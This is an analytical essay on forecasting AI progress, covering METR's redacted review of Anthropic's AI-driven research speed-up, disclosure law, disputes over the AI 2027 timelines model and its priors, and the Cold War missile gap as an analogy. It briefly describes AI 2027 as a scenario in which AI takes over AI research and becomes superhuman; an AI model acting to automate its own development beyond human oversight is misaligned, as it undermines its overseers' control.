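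Some redactions matter less. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR employee, listed the redactions, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of them affected the conclusions.

In the Anthropic case, the redactions affect some conclusions much more than others. Readers can weigh the estimate of 1.9 times against the alternatives METR published, but they can't do the same for the 80% share because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. The cause matters for forecasts because if AI produced the speed-up, better AI could increase it again, whereas a burst of hiring might have only a temporary effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for a forecaster, but the analysis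 behind it is also missing.

Readers have some reasons to trust METR's judgment anyway. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and Mowshowitz writes that its team hadn't expected a large acceleration, so it probably didn't just find what it expected. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hasn't seen the unredacted report, so Cotra's agreement shouldn't count as a second review of the evidence.

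### The August risk report

Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

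The public wording was accurate but understated the acceleration. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably imagine 1.5, and would not know that the company considered 2 plausible. This matters because 2 is also the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

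According to Cotra, a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Cotra takes METR's results to show that Anthropic has crossed it. That is probable but not certain, because Anthropic may have progressed slowly during METR's comparison period, in which case double that rate could fall short of the threshold.

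Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say that current models had doubled its speed.

Anthropic has also withheld evidence that would count against an acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company attributing that model's gains to human research. Anthropic called its interviews with the researchers its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

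### Two statements from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This seemed to contradict Anthropic's experience. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But the new Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which seemed to contradict the company's own account. The company attributed the score to more computing power and organisational investment.

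The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, published on 29 November. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (RSI, AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the recent gains. The headline of DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026) attributes a stronger claim to him, that Gemini is good again "because of RSI".

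The statements can both be true because the October report was about the rate of progress, and Kavukcuoglu was talking about its causes. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year, but would now gain only 6 with the same methods because new ideas have become harder to find. If AI adds the other 4, it is a major factor in the company's gains, but progress is no faster than before.

Writing code faster also doesn't necessarily speed up research much. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter notes that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half of the work can't be reduced, even instant coding can at most double the useful output. Google's researchers may also have to wait for experiments to finish.

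The two statements are harder to reconcile on causes. If Kavukcuoglu meant Argon's gains, he credited AI for what the safety report had attributed to computing power and investment a month earlier. If he meant newer models, AI may have become more useful in the meantime. A safety report and an interview about a company's comeback also encourage different emphases. Outsiders can't tell what explains the difference unless Google publishes its index with dates and an estimate of AI's contribution. Until then, the October report is better evidence about the rate of progress, because it at least refers to a measurement.

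### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and says how far outsiders were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

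California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, which launch documents tend to omit. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it is better suited to punishing lies than optimistic wording. It doesn't cover an inflated programming score, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Material misstatements in a US company's filing for a stock-market listing are riskier because investors can sue over them, which is a reason to give Anthropic's filing more weight than a blog post.

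The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, though the public may get only a summary. They also agree to use strong elicitation and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information.

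Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish everything a forecaster would want, such as all its test results or the date staff began using a model. METR obtained such dates from Anthropic, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It also compared the private risk report with the public one, which is how readers learned about the 1.97 figure. An evaluator who can also run the models could check for weak elicitation. Even then, the company chooses much of the evidence, so such access would not reliably expose a developer determined to mislead its reviewers.

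### Secrecy and disclosure

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports his defence that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because if a description of a research method speeds up every competitor, publishing it leaves everyone less time to deal with the risks. A company that had to publish everything an evaluator saw might also refuse to let evaluators in.

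The argument for withholding information from rivals is much stronger for methods than for totals, because rivals can copy a training technique but not an estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI. They may still learn from such an estimate that automating research is worth a larger investment. The argument is also convenient for any company that wants to hide a bad result, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

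People who want more disclosure point out that the public depends heavily on the companies for information about AI and its risks. Chan and Huamani (2026) make this point in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* and add that Anthropic was about to sell shares when METR's report came out. Brinsa is more concerned about delay, because if a model helps to build its successor, the time between an internal advance and its publication may be the only time anyone could intervene.

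Companies could publish totals promptly and keep methods secret, or show the full evidence only to people bound to confidentiality. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena would give the evidence to people who can act on it, though forecasters would still have to rely on someone else's reading of it. Publishing the redacted figures after a year or so would harm Anthropic less, because its methods would be more outdated by then, and would let outsiders check whether METR's judgment was sound.

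## Unverified priors in models of AI timelines

Timeline models estimate when AI will reach a stated capability, and they usually contain several guesses alongside their measurements. For example, METR could only guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, and forecasters who need that share have to accept METR's guess or make their own. Such a guess is an unverified prior if it affects the model's result and nobody has tested it against data, though it may still turn out to be right.

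### Where the numbers come from

| Origin | Example | When it counts as unverified |
|---|---|---|
| A record of similar cases | How often long research programmes reach their goal | Another reasonable choice of cases gives a different answer |
| A fit to data | METR's seven-month doubling time | The forecast goes beyond the range of the data |
| An expert's guess | How much AI speeds up programmers | Nobody has compared the expert's earlier guesses with outcomes |
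| An earlier model | An old estimate of the computing power AI will need | Nobody has rechecked the original value |

Even a prior based on past cases depends on how those cases are counted. Sarma and colleagues describe a framework by the researcher Tom Davidson that applies Laplace's rule of succession to general AI. After n failed attempts and no successes, the rule gives a chance of m / (n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m attempts will succeed. If every year since the field's founding in 1956 counts as a failed attempt, n is 70, and the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or 12%. But researchers now do far more each year than they did in the 1960s. If an attempt instead means a fixed amount of research effort, and the next ten years contain as much effort as the last 70, the chance is 70/141, or about 50%. Davidson's own estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of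 the century, depending on choices like this one.

A fitted value is the best supported of the four, but only within the range of its data. METR's doubling time describes 2019 to 2025, so anyone who uses it to forecast 2030 is assuming that the same process continues.

Guesses by well-informed people can be far off. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. The later estimate was about 20 times, and the author considers a factor well above 100 plausible. A fivefold error is 2.3 doublings, or 15 months of progress at 6.5 months per doubling. The author had published the original guess, so readers can compare it with the later estimate.

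A model that copies values from an earlier model also copies any errors in them. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, based many of its modelling choices on another of Davidson's models, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group writes that some key values in Davidson's model seem to have been far off, and that correcting them moves its median date from around 2040 to around 2030. A later model that copied the old values would be off by about ten years, even if its own code and reasoning had no errors.

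### Ten doublings from five hours

A model that extends METR's trend shows how much one untested number can matter. Suppose the best time horizon is now five hours, and a forecaster wants to know when it will have doubled ten times, to 5,120 hours. That is about two and a half years of full-time work. Suppose also that the next doubling takes 6.5 months, and that each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. The total time in months is

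T = 6.5 × (1 − r¹⁰) / (1 − r)

or simply 65 months if r is 1.

| r | Time to the target | Length of the tenth doubling | Extra delay if the true starting value is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 years | 2.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.0 | 5.4 years | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 1.1 | 8.6 years | 15.3 months | 16.9 months |

Changing r by 10% in either direction moves the date by two to three years. A twofold error in the starting value is larger than most disagreements between testers, but it moves the date by only 6.5 months if r is 1.

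Values of r below 1 also imply, strangely, that the horizon becomes infinite in a finite time. With r at 0.9, an infinite number of doublings takes 6.5 / 0.1 = 65 months, or about 5.4 years. The constant trend completes ten doublings in the same period.

In the January note on misreadings of time horizons, the METR author accepts that growth will eventually speed up in this way, since an AI that can do everything people can do has no limit on the length of the tasks it can complete. But the author warns that the AI Futures Project's model is very sensitive to the exact amount of speedup, "which we have little data on". Changing this parameter can move the model's date for the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

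### The dispute over AI 2027

The best-known argument about such parameters concerns the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superhuman. The model forecast when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any programming task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

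The model used two methods. One extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to the length needed for a superhuman coder, with a 45% weight on faster-than-exponential growth. The other started from the date when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work at an AI company. Both assumed that AI would speed up AI research in the meantime.

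In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. As the AI Futures Project quotes and summarises it, there were five main objections:

- A model should have a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before people make decisions with it, and this one had neither.
- The case for faster-than-exponential growth was weak, although the forecast depended on it.
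- Run backwards, the model matched neither the time horizons METR had measured nor any plausible history of how much AI had sped up research.
- Many other curves fit the same data and lead to quite different futures.
- The code contained errors, and the second method combined its parts badly.

titotal declined to offer a rival model, arguing that precise yearly forecasts only make people overconfident.

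The AI Futures Project conceded that the code had calculated the speed-up from AI wrongly between its present and future values. Fixing this bug alone moved the median by about nine months. The group agreed that one argument for faster growth was flawed and the rest underdeveloped, and admitted that it hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. Peter Johnson, another critic, had found further problems, and the group paid him and titotal $500 each. All the corrections together, including a few of the group's own, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with one author's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

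In April 2025 the original median was 28 months away and the corrected one was 55, so the errors had roughly halved the forecast wait. The group calls such errors normal in a young field. If so, other models that few outsiders have checked are likely to need corrections of this size.

The group still defends faster-than-exponential growth and now thinks that 45% was too low. It repeats the argument that an AI better than people at everything would have an infinite horizon. It adds that going from a 1,000-year task to a 2,000-year task mostly requires more of the same planning ability, so late doublings should come faster than early ones. The first argument shows that growth must speed up at some point if AI ever gets that good, but not that it will do so this decade. The second is plausible but doesn't determine the value of r. It also leads to odd results. With r at 0.9, the horizon would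 double from about 1,300 years of work to 2,600 in less than four weeks, and it is hard to see what would change about a model in that time. titotal has raised a similar difficulty.

The group's main defence is that everyone has to make decisions that depend on when general AI arrives, and that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition. Someone who refuses to consider the question when choosing whether to go to law school is in effect assuming that general AI is far away. The group compares its work to war games about Taiwan, which armies find useful although nobody expects the games to predict a war. It says that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone" and that it never asked people to trust the model completely.

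This is a good answer to the objection that the model should never have been published, but a weaker answer to titotal's complaint about validation, because a model can make an intuition look like a measurement. Publishing the code helped a lot here because people could check it and find the nine-month bug, which they couldn't have done with an intuition alone.

Part of the public argument about AI 2027 was over its title. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for general AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median.

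### What the same group forecasts now

The group has since replaced its model, and its forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that his median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that it had moved to November 2027 by August.

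| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August update calls the time-horizon method serviceable but lists "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about r. The group therefore added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder requires. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the methods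 differ only in how they estimate the compute requirement, so their agreement is little evidence of whether effective compute will grow as fast as the model assumes.

On 10 November, less than three months later, the group published a forecast with much shorter timelines, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

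From METR's figures, they calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is consistent with AI causing 80% of the acceleration, since Anthropic would then have reached 1.2 without AI, and METR's total of 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. The result depends on both the total and AI's share. With an 80% share, the result would be 1.2 if the total were 1.3 and 2.1 if the total were 3. METR said that neither total would surprise it. With a total of 2 and a 50% share, the result would be 1.3.

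凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new forecast, says that Anthropic's internal index had gone from rising about 15 points a year to about 29, but stresses that the 80% is a subjective estimate. It adds that METR thought causes other than AI probably also played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025, a caveat that many retellings of the forecast omit.

The November post combines several methods. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also used its existing model with its old parameters and kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027, and it moved later when the group also required those futures to match a smaller speed-up in May.

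Filtering is a legitimate way to update a model, but here the result depends heavily on untested assumptions. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, the model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. The futures that pass the filter therefore come from the extreme tail of the model's distribution, where the shape of the authors' guesses matters most.

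A result this surprising should also make a reader doubt the model. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model in August, and that a rival model would have given the observed speed-up a 30% chance, compared with this model's 4%. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should now be (0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3), or about 55%. The group discusses several possible reasons its model was wrong but reaches no firm conclusion.

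Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a different step, the one from an automated AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field. That step may require data from outside AI research, which could take a long time to collect. The model treats it as just another research milestone. METR's evidence concerns how far AI has automated AI research and does not test that assumption, so it gives readers who already doubted the assumption no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli had earlier endorsed METR's findings and still accepts them as evidence of automation, but suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

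Estimates also differ on how benchmark results translate into work at AI companies. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks. Redwood Research estimates that the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen internal ones is a factor of two or three. These figures have different baselines, because Naam converts index scores into horizons while Redwood Research starts from METR's own kind of task, but a forecaster still has to choose a factor. If horizons double every 6.5 months, a factor of three delays the forecast by 10 months and a factor of 33 delays it by 33 months.

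### RAND's review of forecasting methods

The AI Futures Project's model has had more outside scrutiny than most. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues find that single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, and that nobody has systematically reproduced the models' results, looked for coding errors or tested other assumptions.

One example is Biological Anchors, a model Cotra built in 2020. It estimates how much computing power general AI would need from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, then projects when developers will be able to afford that much. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in such estimates can move the result by decades. In 2020, Cotra's median forecast was around 2050, and in 2022 it was around 2040. Others who put newer trends into models of this kind get about 2030. Sarma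 and colleagues point out that the link between matching the brain's computing power and having general AI is itself an assumption.

They rate specific date predictions as a weak signal and trends in computing power and investment as strong ones. They recommend that independent teams rebuild the main models, that red teams try to break them, and that someone publish a comparison of each model's assumptions.

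Forecasters' ties to the industry are another concern. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasting communities and AI labs share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. *AI 2027*, for instance, lists experience at OpenAI among its sources. Insiders see evidence that others don't, but several forecasts may then rest on the same conversations. A prediction of early success can also bring that success forward by attracting money and talent.

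The review isn't completely independent either. Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts it discusses, gave feedback on it, though so did the sceptic Arvind Narayanan. It discloses that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all products of leading AI companies, did most of the drafting. The human team checked every reference and had to correct invented citations, outdated facts and claims that were more confident than their sources. The team saw no sign that the models' errors favoured one side. But who drafted the review matters less than how easily readers can check its judgments about the field against the forecasting models it names.

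### Do unverified priors distort forecasts?

The case against these numbers is stronger when its steps are separate:

1. The date from a timeline model depends heavily on at least one input that data barely constrain.
2. The modeller has to choose that input, so the choice largely determines the date.
3. Modellers tend to make similar errors, so averaging their forecasts doesn't remove them.
4. Readers trust the date more than they would trust the choice behind it.

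If all four are true, such models mislead people even when every calculation is correct.

The first premise holds for models that run many doublings into the future, as the range from 2028 to 2050 shows, but not for a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, because r has little effect over such a short period.

The second claim is mostly true but too strong. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland made different choices in the same model, and their medians came out more than two years apart. But evidence moved both medians to 2027 within three months, so their forecasts still responded to data.

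The third premise has less support. Forecasters in the same network are likely to make similar errors, but forecasters overall have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, while professional forecasters have repeatedly predicted slower progress than occurred. Averaging forecasts from different communities should therefore cancel some of the error, though averaging forecasts from three colleagues may not.

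Hardly anyone has tested how models of AI timelines affect readers' beliefs. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about the meaning of "2027", which suggests that many readers had taken the date too literally. But a model may have little effect on readers who already hold firm views. Readers who know a forecast only from its headline are probably the most likely to be misled.

The usual objection, that no forecast can do without priors, is correct and also applies to titotal's advice. titotal recommends plans that would survive extreme uncertainty, but two people who could both call themselves extremely uncertain will plan very differently if one gives equal probability to each of the next thousand years and the other gives substantial probability to the next five.

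A forecaster must use some prior, but that doesn't justify presenting only one value when others are equally reasonable, or leaving a value untested when data exist. It is reasonable to ask forecasters to say where each important number came from and how much the forecast would change if that number were wrong.

### Three remedies

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how the result changes. The August update includes a model simple enough for us to do this by hand. It defines "uplift" as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until uplift reaches the level required for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median values are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The table shows how this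 waiting time changes when one value is changed at a time.

| Input changed | Reason for the other value | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift now: 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| Uplift now: 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time: 3.6 months | Growth in the staff's answers | November 2027 |
| Required uplift: 32 | The group's full model | September 2028 |

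The starting value matters most here because the two sources for it disagree so much. Growth applies to the excess over 1, which is 0.04 for an uplift of 1.04 and 3 for an uplift of 4, or 75 times as much. Neither source is good. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and employees of an AI company probably exaggerate. If the employees always exaggerate in the same proportion, the growth rate in their answers could still be right. The table gives a clear reason to pay for a better measurement of uplift.

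Sensitivity analysis can't find every problem in a model. The reasonable range for each input is often a guess too. Changing the inputs also doesn't test the model's structure, such as Tadepalli's disputed step, and may not reveal a bug in the code.

Running the model backwards would probably have caught that bug. The AI Futures Project says the bug was largely responsible for the poor match with the past, and that the faster-than-exponential version's match looked much better after the fix. The group calls this lucky, because it hadn't designed the model to fit the past. The exponential version matched the past less well than before.

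Curves that fit the same past data can give different forecasts. If GPT-2's time horizon in early 2019 was three seconds, one of two values that the METR author mentions, and Claude Opus 4.5's in late 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes, the horizon doubled about 12.5 times in 81 months. A constant doubling time of 6.5 months fits these two points, but so does a curve on which each doubling takes 5% less time than the last and the next one takes 4.5 months. Ten more doublings would take 5.4 years on the first curve and three years on the second. The points in between could help to choose between the curves, but METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction.

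The check rules out some options. If r had been 0.9 all along and the next doubling took 6.5 months, models would have reached the three-second horizon in about 2011, eight years before GPT-2. A modeller can avoid this result by assuming that r starts to change only now, but past data can't test that assumption.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeover of AI research that the scenario spreads over 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65% figure groups the predictions by type before averaging, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August their group put it at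 70% to 90%. In November the group calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A model can predict benchmark progress too early and the quantity that matters most for its final date too late, so forecasters should publish a separate score for each.

The third remedy is to publish a range of priors. The AI Futures Project does this better than most by giving three people's full distributions and letting visitors to its website change the parameters. Readers can see that the forecasters' medians differed in August, and that Lifland gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070. However, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the site switched its default from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion. Visitors who don't change the settings would now see Kokotajlo's date, which in August was 26 months earlier than Lifland's.

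A range also reflects only the views of the people who supplied it. In August, each of the three forecasters gave less than a 4% chance in the model to the speed-up that they inferred in November. A wider group, including some who think that automated research will run into bottlenecks, might not have given that speed-up a higher chance, but their range would have reflected Tadepalli's objection.

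### Assuming slow progress

People who distrust these models often assume that change will be gradual, but that assumption also needs evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, predicted scores on AI benchmarks. Both groups underestimated progress, and the actual score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, fell in the far upper tail of their forecast distributions. In the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters again underestimated progress.

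Long-range forecasts have the same history. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two expert surveys a year apart. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for general AI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If forecasters had used their evidence well, their revisions should have gone in both directions. Year after year of revisions in the same direction suggests that they gave too much weight to an assumption of slow progress. (Some of the older predictions had a different fault. Forecasters have tended to place general AI 15 to 25 years away whatever the current year, which suggests habit more than analysis.)

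Forecasters can also be too cautious when they follow the data. The long-run trend implied a best time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours allowed for some acceleration but soon looked too low.

Under the doubling formula, someone who is sure that AI won't reach the 5,120-hour target before 2040 must assume that r is about 1.2, so that each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, starting now. The tenth doubling would take almost three years. A shortage of money, chips or training data could cause such a slowdown, but METR estimates a doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023, which is faster than the long-run trend.

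## Capability estimates in models of international competition

Governments also act on capability estimates that they can't verify, and they usually worry most about estimates of a rival's capability. A strategic model turns a belief about the rival into advice. Its user lists the possible actions, gives each a payoff for every position the rival might be in, and weights the payoffs by the probability of each position.

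### From a belief to advice

Suppose a government can either race to build more powerful AI or hold back. Racing is worth 4 whatever the rival does, because it is expensive and risky but prevents the worst outcome. Holding back is worth 10 if the rival is far behind, since there is then time to make the technology safe, and 0 if the rival is close. If p is the chance of a close rival, holding back is worth 10(1 − p) on average. That is less than 4 when p is above 60%, so in this model the government should race above that point and hold back below it.

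| Chance of a close rival | Racing | Restraint | Advice | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 7 | Hold back | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | Hold back | 2.0 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | Either | 2.4 |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | Race | 1.8 |
| 95% | 4 | 0.5 | Race | 0.3 |

Two analysts who put the chance at 50% and 70% would both call themselves unsure, but the model gives them opposite advice.

The last column gives the value of learning for certain, before choosing, whether the rival is close. If the probability that the rival is close is 70%, a government with this information would race in 70% of cases and hold back in the rest, for an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8. Racing without the information yields 4, so the information is worth 1.8. It is worth most at the threshold and very little when the government is already almost certain.

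The payoffs are usually guesses too. If restraint still had a payoff of 3 against a close rival, the threshold would rise to 86%, and restraint would be the better choice in the model under both analysts' estimates. If racing had a payoff of 6, the threshold would fall to 40%, and racing would be the better choice under both.

Mateusz, a researcher who wrote about the AI race for the think tank Convergence Analysis, separates the argument for racing into four claims: that some AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, that the country could build such an AI soon enough to justify the cost, and that trying would be its best option even after rivals reacted. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance.

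### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, US intelligence agencies badly overestimated the Soviet Union's future missile force. The Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in the summer of 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a declassified set of papers, cites a December 1957 estimate that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 the agencies forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, and had hardly changed this figure by the presidential election in November. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the "gap" came from comparing such forecasts with the number of missiles the United States planned to have.

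The agencies had good evidence that the missile worked, because they could monitor test launches. They knew much less about how many the Soviets were building. In a draft briefing note from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers, but could not because the threat was too important.

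They also reasoned that having no firm evidence of deployment did not show that nothing had been deployed. Whether that is sensible depends on how much of the country they could see. The sites that analysts later found typically had eight launchers each, so a force of 140 would fill about 18 sites. If each site was equally likely to be anywhere in the likely areas, someone who could see 5% of those areas would miss all 18 sites about 40% of the time. Someone who could see half would miss them all about once in 260,000 times.

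By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half. The estimate that followed, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (Office of the Historian, 1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The February 1960 forecast had therefore been too high by a factor of 6 to 20. Bird (2013) credits the breakthrough to the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, while a CIA (1975) essay also credits clandestine sources and intercepted communications. Analysts had identified three ICBM complexes, all still under construction, and found that many other suspected areas had none.

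The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and to concentrate on a smaller successor. The agencies had therefore kept overestimating the Soviet ICBM force for about three years after that decision made their estimates wrong. During those years, Americans elected a president and the United States rushed to build its own ICBMs.

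Gathering more opinions hadn't improved the estimates much, because all the agencies shared the same evidence. The CIA alone consulted 40 outside missile advisers in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, often argued for higher estimates, and the Army for lower ones. Even in September 1961, the Air Force's intelligence chief still estimated about 50 Soviet launchers, partly because Soviet foreign policy was so aggressive, which meant inferring a capability from an intention.

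The story has also been retold inaccurately. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg as saying that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. The September text gives a range of 10 to 25, and says that Plesetsk might have as few as two launchers but could have four or more. The CIA later lowered the range, so four may be closer to the truth, but the September estimate did not find exactly four.

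The agencies also underestimated Soviet progress. The National Security Archive (2020) writes that before satellites the United States had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian gives 205 to 235 Soviet launchers for mid-1964, so the force predicted for mid-1961 did arrive, at most three years late.

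The comparison between Soviet missiles and AI fails in several ways. Soviet officials hid their missiles, whereas many Chinese developers release open-weight models that American testers can run themselves. The missile estimates showed the Soviet Union pulling ahead, but most measurements of AI show China a few months behind. Analysts could settle the missile question by counting launchers, but AI capability has no equivalent unit to count. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its models can do. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin, warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake. Governments today therefore have much better evidence about a rival's released models than the CIA had about missiles, but not about its unreleased models or plans.

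### The gap between American and Chinese models

In March 2026 the SPAR project on reporting bias also measured the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The gap ranged from 1.4% to 6.8% across three metrics.

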